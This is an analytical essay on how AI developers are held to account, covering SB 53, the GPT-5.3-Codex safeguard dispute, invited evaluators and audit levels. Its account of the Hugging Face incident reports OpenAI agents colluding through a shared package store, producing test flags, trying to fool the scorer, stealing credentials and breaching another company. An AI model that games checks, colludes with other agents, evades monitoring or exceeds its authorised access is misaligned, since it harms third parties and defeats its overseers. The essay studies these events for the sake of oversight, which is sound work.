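In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

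On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

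This is probably close to the best that self-accountability can do. Both companies gave up time in a race where it matters a great deal, and both told the public why. OpenAI's staff found a fault, and the company acted on it before any customer had used the model. A regulator relying on documents would have been slower and might never have heard about the problem.

The delays may not have improved safety much, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already told Fortune (2026) that an earlier slowdown was a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead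 of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Outsiders hear only about the delays that companies announce. If a third developer had got test results as bad as GPT-6.1's in the same month, kept them private and released its model anyway, the public would have seen an ordinary product launch. We therefore can't infer from two cases of restraint how often companies restrain themselves when they should. Each company also decides when the problem is solved. Outsiders depend on what OpenAI publishes to know whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

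### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers have tried to measure whether companies across the AI industry keep their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the files of numbers needed to run a copy of the model.

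*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The commitment on protecting weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored a point if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

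OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google scored 76.7%, and the average was 53.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 received no points. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them.

The scores measure what companies could show rather than what they did, though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guards its weights closely but prefers not to explain how could therefore score too low. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection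 of some abuse.

Wang and colleagues had to make choices like these because the commitments were vague. Companies had promised to work on "advancing privacy", for instance, but nobody had defined how much was enough. The White House had also created no way to monitor the companies. Academics made the first comprehensive attempt to judge them two years later, with no access to internal records and no power to act on a low score.

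### California makes the frameworks binding

California was the first US state to give such promises legal force, through SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, SB 1047, and then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

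Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties under the law. Certain frontier developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new frontier model available, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

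SB 53 also requires a company to follow the framework it publishes and bars it from making misleading statements about whether it has done so (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A company that breaks either rule risks a fine. Companies can still choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards, and can change them later if they publish the new version and a justification. The law therefore holds companies to their current commitments without setting a required level of safety.

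Legislators left so much to the companies because of what *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule written today may entrench a bad policy, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose their reasoning. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the findings in later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

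"Trust but verify" depends on the government being able to check a company's claims. If it cannot, the company files more paperwork but the government still has to take its word. Ziosi and co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step and think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that developers should be transparent about how they manage catastrophic risks but needed flexibility in how they did it. Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic also said transparency commitments under the law "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned its promise to pause training and gave its reasons. It had made that promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary, and had put its SB 53 duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance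 Framework. The law discourages companies from quietly departing from their frameworks, but they can still do so publicly.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over these duties began within weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning bad behavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed the model without these safeguards and had thereby broken SB 53.

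OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied. It argued that a model needs these safeguards only if it has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not "look ambiguous" to him.

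The wording favours the critics. OpenAI lists risks in one column of a table and the safeguards for them in the next. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, in a passage about models that might get round OpenAI's monitoring. The safeguards column contains no such condition, and a reader who wanted to know what OpenAI had promised would naturally look there. OpenAI's reading does fit the safeguards' purpose, though, because the table describes a threat to its monitoring only for models that are also autonomous.

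Even a ruling on the wording would not have settled the case. The Midas Project would also have needed to show that OpenAI was using the model widely inside the company, which outsiders cannot easily find out. If OpenAI's reading was correct, somebody still had to judge whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test. It relied on indirect tests and on the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

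The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. At the time of Nolan's report, nobody with legal authority had decided who was right, and in the meantime OpenAI could act on its own interpretation. The Midas Project had no right to a decision, or even to learn whether anyone was considering its complaint.

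Companies normally interpret their own safety frameworks. In 2025, Anthropic stated in a footnote to its policy that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer. SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to make the final decision instead. This power is valuable, but it helps outsiders only if the attorney general uses it.

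### Do enforceable promises reward vague ones?

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had made a specific written commitment. If the framework had promised "appropriate safeguards" for High models, the group would have had very little basis for a complaint. This suggests an objection to laws like SB 53, which penalise a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, so any competent lawyer will recommend the vague one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

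OpenAI's next step is consistent with the objection. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the complaint, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, the company names this document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The new document sorts models into tiers, and its second tier for cyberattacks repeats much of the Preparedness Framework's definition of High. The Preparedness Framework lists four requirements next to that definition, including the disputed safeguards against misalignment, but the new document lists none next to the tier. Instead, OpenAI says it will tailor its measures "as appropriate" to bring risks down to "acceptable levels". The third tier repeats the definition of Critical but omits the instruction to halt development.

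If the attorney general can enforce only the newer document, OpenAI is now legally bound to much less. That doesn't prove OpenAI was trying to escape its promises, since it also wrote the document to meet European rules and says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

On the other hand, companies made vague commitments long before they could be fined for breaking precise ones. The White House commitments carried no penalties, yet some were so vague that Wang and colleagues could barely score them. Anthropic replaced several fixed testing rules with more general ones in October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a reader complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version gave no level of assurance for its safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". Companies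 like to keep their options open, and they are also unsure which tests will still make sense in a year. Legal penalties give them another reason to be vague, but removing the penalties would probably not make them precise.

A better response is to require a minimum level of detail in frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed frameworks must be among the choices that California still has to make. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A rule like that would have made OpenAI say before February whether its safeguards depended on autonomy, and how it would measure autonomy. A company could still choose its own tests and replace them when they went out of date, provided it said before running each one what result would count as crossing the threshold.

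### The five questions, with and without SB 53

A company decides nearly everything in its own safety framework, including the capabilities, thresholds and tests. SB 53 requires it to address catastrophic risk but leaves the rest to its discretion. The company also holds most of the evidence of whether it has complied. California's Office of Emergency Services now receives risk assessments that the public does not, but the developers write them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI held nearly all of the most important evidence, which concerned how it used the model and how autonomous the model was.

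Companies often give reasons for their decisions. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause is longer and more candid than many government departments would give, and SB 53 now requires companies to justify changes to the frameworks it covers. But neither Anthropic's explanation nor the law gives critics a right to have follow-up questions answered. OpenAI responded to the Midas Project's allegation through a journalist, but it could have declined to.

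Outsiders can publish whatever they conclude, as Wang and colleagues did, while insiders know more but have more to lose by speaking. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and SB 53 includes whistleblower protections. These provisions could matter a great deal because an employee may be the only person able to tell the public that a company has ignored its own framework.

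SB 53 makes the most difference to the fifth question. Without it, a company that breaks its framework faces criticism and perhaps the loss of some customers and staff. The law lets the attorney general seek a fine, and lets a judge reject the company's interpretation of its framework. But the attorney general can enforce only what the company has promised, and the company can replace an inconvenient promise before breaking it.

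## When a company invites outside evaluators, who controls the questions and the report?

Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed the admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Developers usually address this by inviting outsiders to see more than the public does and report what they find. Because the company invites these evaluators, it can attach conditions, which largely determine whether they can hold it to account.

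### The usual terms

METR, a non-profit in California, does much of this work. Its updates page lists ten such jobs between October 2025 and November 2026, seven for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. In some, METR tested a model before release. In others, it reviewed a company's own risk report or spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems a company uses to monitor its agents.

The company decides how much access to give. An evaluator may get little more access than a paying customer, or may also get a version of the model without safeguards, records of its reasoning, internal documents and time with staff. The company also largely decides how long the work can take. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Several said the time a proper evaluation needs often conflicts with commercial pressure to release quickly.

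Donors fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It can still do little of its assessment work without the companies' permission.

Evaluators usually agree to keep the company's secrets, and the company checks their draft before publication. METR has said that it did some of its early work entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The terms have improved since then. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its risk report both with and without redactions. A reviewer who has seen both versions can tell the public whether the missing passages matter. But METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it warned that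 its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

Companies have good reasons for some of these conditions. An evaluator's notes on how to get around a safeguard would help criminals, and evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they reached nothing sensitive.

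Government institutes test models on similar terms. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A government institute can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and take its concerns directly to ministers. But experts told Staufer and colleagues that companies give outside evaluators access voluntarily. A government body with no legal right to test a model depends on the company's goodwill, as METR does.

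Companies can also cite government testing without revealing much about it. When British parliamentarians complained about Gemini 2.5 in 2025, Google replied that the AI Security Institute had checked the model, but did not say what the institute had looked for, how long it had spent or what it had found.

### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

The most demanding test of invited evaluation so far began when OpenAI's agents carried out an attack without the company's knowledge. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The researchers who built ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw.

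OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but on 8 July some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they reasoned that the automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

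The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to evade a check that OpenAI had never switched on. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July another ran its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined in before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

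Hugging Face could reconstruct what had happened on its servers and published a technical account later that month. Only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and written reasoning, so only OpenAI could explain why the agents had acted as they did, or give someone else the records needed to try.

### What the investigators could ask

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers should investigate incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The next day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed terms with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood would try to answer seven questions:

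1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main things they did, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and if so how?
7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The request was reasonable, since the impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating, but it also directed attention to a test that OpenAI had not designed.

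The agreement left out three other subjects that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be corrected. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

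The investigators could therefore ask a great deal about what the agents had done but very little about what OpenAI had done. This is a serious limitation because the company is accountable, not the model. In the signalling case, the equivalent would be a committee that could study how the signals failed but could not ask who had read the engineer's memo.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But by its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither.

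### Six days on the premises

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it can distort the picture of what the agents usually did.

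After reading the investigators' first report, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to run more experiments and clear up how it had assembled the data. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts.

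By the end, they had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

The extra visits made the report more accurate. PHASEONE appears often in the agents' messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they might well have published the mistake.

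The investigators could not run the model that was mainly responsible. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"). OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was an understandable precaution after an attack on another company, but it meant that the investigators could not, for instance, remove the impossible exercises and test whether HPIM still cheated on the rest.

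The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them instead, using about $400,000 worth of free API credits, which pay for automated access to a model. At their request, OpenAI raised the limit on how fast they could use the model, eventually to ten times the original rate.

Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but said they could not rule it out.

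### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

The investigators could at least tell readers about the effect of OpenAI's redactions. At the top of their report, they state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing "that was important to our conclusions". One exception is the quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI included more than 100, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts in the public report, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used HPIM.

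A statement like this is much better than silence, because readers would otherwise have no idea whether the gaps mattered. But they still have to trust the investigators' view of what was important.

OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrets, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They explain in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents. They write that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They say they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

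They deserve credit for admitting this, since few readers would have guessed the details. But the admission points to a problem that better redaction rules would not solve. Readers can see that a passage is missing if the authors mark it, but they cannot see where the authors chose a milder word. METR may have made the right choice, because a harsher report could have led companies to keep the next incident to themselves, and the public would then know less. Still, an investigator who needs the company's permission for the next investigation has a reason to be lenient in this one.

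### Was the investigation independent?

Wijk and colleagues had some grounds for calling the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still under way, let them question its staff and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

The investigators also uncovered facts that the public might not otherwise have learned. They showed that the agents could already produce the answers to the test and were trying to disguise how they had got them, whereas many media accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The 91-page report by METR and Redwood quotes many of the agents' messages. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, 26 August, and Forlini noted that it contained none of the messages, although OpenAI staff had shown some at a conference earlier that month.

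Critics denied that the investigation was independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, limited the questions, supplied the data and computing power, and kept the right to redact the result, and it could leave METR out next time. They thought the company got the good publicity of an independent inquiry without giving up control of it. One argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn if OpenAI would not let them examine how the agents' cooperation began. Another wanted them to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as an accident investigation board.

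The critics are right about the terms, but withdrawing would probably have been a mistake. The public would have been left with only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts, neither of which explained the agents' reasoning in nearly as much detail. Invited work can also expose weaknesses in a company's safeguards. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents during three weeks of testing.

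I would not call the precedent excellent, though.

The next company to have an accident could allow a careful study of its agents but rule out any questions about its own decisions.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a closer and more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would admit such a team whatever its competitors did.

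Having outside evaluators work on site could fix several of the problems at OpenAI. Evaluators already there would not have to negotiate a new list of questions after every incident. They could also examine training, which investigators could not do in the Hugging Face case, and might notice trouble before the company does.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that outside evaluators could publish their findings under Amodei's plan. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, predicted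 that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's objection seems too strong, because some findings would help attackers. Edwards's objection is harder to answer, because much of what a frontier developer knows is proprietary, including how it trains its models. OpenAI withheld details of HPIM's training as intellectual property, and those details may explain the attack. A company can follow Amodei's rule by leaving every unfavourable conclusion in the report, and still remove most of the evidence for those conclusions.

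Both experts also worried that embedded evaluators would come to identify with the company. Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo imagined evaluators enjoying Friday drinks with people they were supposed to criticise. Yet Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who got to know a company's staff well enough to understand its work would probably come to like some of them.

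*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. The last point undermines Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisors' authority.

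Anthropic began to carry out the plan within weeks. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no equity in the company they assess. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

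Six METR employees received equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that the company could require redactions. Both descriptions are accurate, and a case three weeks later showed how the two rules work together.

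### An unwelcome finding

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses what Anthropic told the public in August about using AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic gave METR the private version of its risk report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

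Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

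Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, but METR could because it had both versions. Its right to publish unfavourable conclusions evidently let it tell the public that the difference mattered. News organisations covered the finding, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted it with Amodei's own appeals to slow down.

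According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this review, which is broader than the three categories in Amodei's proposal. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but Brinsa complained that the public "got the verdict without the evidence".

Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on the OpenAI investigation, had explained in September why that is a problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove false. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on what it means. METR's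 conclusions depend much more on its own judgement, and other researchers can correct that judgement only if they can see what it was based on.

Anthropic did not have to accept METR's view, and later that month it placed Claude Fable 5.2 below its threshold for automated research.

### What an audit card would disclose

The terms of an evaluation affect how much its results are worth, so Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish them in a standard form, which they call an audit card. It would cover six subjects:

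- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the results will go out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and funding they had
- how they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Evaluators would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

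Staufer and colleagues then checked how much of this appeared in 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and others by outside evaluators. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on every element for how fully it covered the subject, not for the quality of the evaluation. Reports usually described the scope and methods. Only seven specified the evaluators' access and resources, and only three gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. All three came from developers and mostly described the terms for people who took part in the tests as a human baseline. The outside evaluators' reports, including those by METR and the government institutes, all scored zero on that element.

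The joint British and American reports otherwise did fairly well, averaging 1.25 compared with 0.86 for all 20. An earlier report by the British institute alone averaged 0.67.

By this standard, the report on the Hugging Face attack is a great improvement. Wijk and colleagues name the investigators, list what they could and could not examine, describe the data and its gaps, and disclose the free credits, OpenAI's redaction rights and their worries about future access. Critics of the investigation based most of their objections on information in the report itself.

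An audit card would make bad terms visible and let people compare one company's terms with another's, though it would not have given the investigators more questions or more time. With one, the parliamentarians who asked about Gemini 2.5 could have seen at once whether the AI Security Institute had tested the released version and whether the institute was free to publish. Few rules currently require such disclosure. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for evaluators to disclose their access and resources, and none of the six company policies did.

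### The five questions for invited evaluators

Invited evaluators can ask their own questions and follow up on the answers, which readers of a model card cannot do. But the company still decides which subjects they can ask about. OpenAI ruled out most questions about its own conduct. Anthropic gives embedded evaluators a much broader remit, but it also set that remit itself.

Outside evaluators see far more evidence than the public does, and they can partly check whether it is complete. At OpenAI, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to agents in their transcripts. They concluded that the agents in those transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had to rely on the company's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

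The nine OpenAI researchers who spoke to the investigators seem to have been open and helpful. They were explaining what the agents had done, but the investigation did not require anyone to justify how OpenAI had supervised those agents. Anthropic's staff may well give METR's team fuller reasons for the company's decisions, but METR cannot penalise a refusal.

METR had partial control over publication. It published a conclusion that Anthropic must have disliked, and in both cases it could say whether the redactions mattered. But neither company gave it the right to publish the evidence if the company objected.

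The evaluators cannot impose any consequence beyond bad publicity. They cannot fine a developer, delay a release or order a change to its safeguards, and they risk losing their access if the company no longer finds the relationship worthwhile. A law could remove that risk by requiring companies to admit evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei included embedded evaluators among the five elements he wants in federal legislation.

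## Would compulsory audits make companies answerable?

Compulsory audits would give outsiders a right of access that invited evaluators lack. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits of frontier developers. A bill in Congress would go further, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by the end of December. Under all three arrangements, though, the company picks its own auditor, and evidence from another industry suggests that this can ruin an audit.

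### Three jobs called auditing

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs. The dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex shows how they differ.

Someone testing the model would have given it long tasks to see how well it worked without human direction. Someone checking OpenAI's compliance with its own Preparedness Framework would have asked whether the company had the required safeguards. Someone auditing OpenAI against an outside standard would have asked whether those safeguards were good enough. OpenAI could have followed a weak framework perfectly and still failed to meet a good outside standard.

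Tests of a model can mislead people about the company even when every result is correct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. A developer has many models, and an auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, which no test of OpenAI's public products would have covered. A developer may also change a model's settings after the test. It may protect its public product well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its staff make decisions.

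A compliance check compares the company's conduct with rules that the company wrote and may have left vague. The check is still worth having, since it could catch a company that ignores its policy or misleads people about following it.

An outside standard would be better, but nobody has written one with enough detail. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023. It is also "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

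### How much can an auditor see?

Two auditors might both report that they found nothing wrong, even if one spent three weeks querying a model and the other spent three years inside the company. To help readers tell such reports apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence the audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

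At AAL-1, or limited assurance, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on one system. It can query several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also sees a few internal documents and interviews some key staff. It could discover that a model can write working attack code, or that a company has no paperwork to support a stated policy. But it largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so it would probably miss a difference between the paperwork and what staff do, or a model that nobody mentioned.

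An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers itself. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, has some access to the model's internal workings, reads the records of release decisions and interviews staff in several departments. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. These checks could expose cherry-picked results or a release that skipped a required step. The auditor still assumes that its samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving it.

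At AAL-3, or high assurance, a lead auditor and its subcontractors have full access to the company for several years, including its models, training data and internal messages about safety. They review major decisions as the company makes them. They also track how it uses its computing power, which should reveal any large training run it has not disclosed. They have to trust that their monitoring tools work and that nobody has tampered with them.

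AAL-4, or very high assurance, is meant to work even if the company is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams would use tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. An evasion technique that nobody had thought of could still defeat these measures. Brundage and colleagues borrow from how arms control treaties are verified, and suggest that the United States and China might need audits of this kind to trust each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

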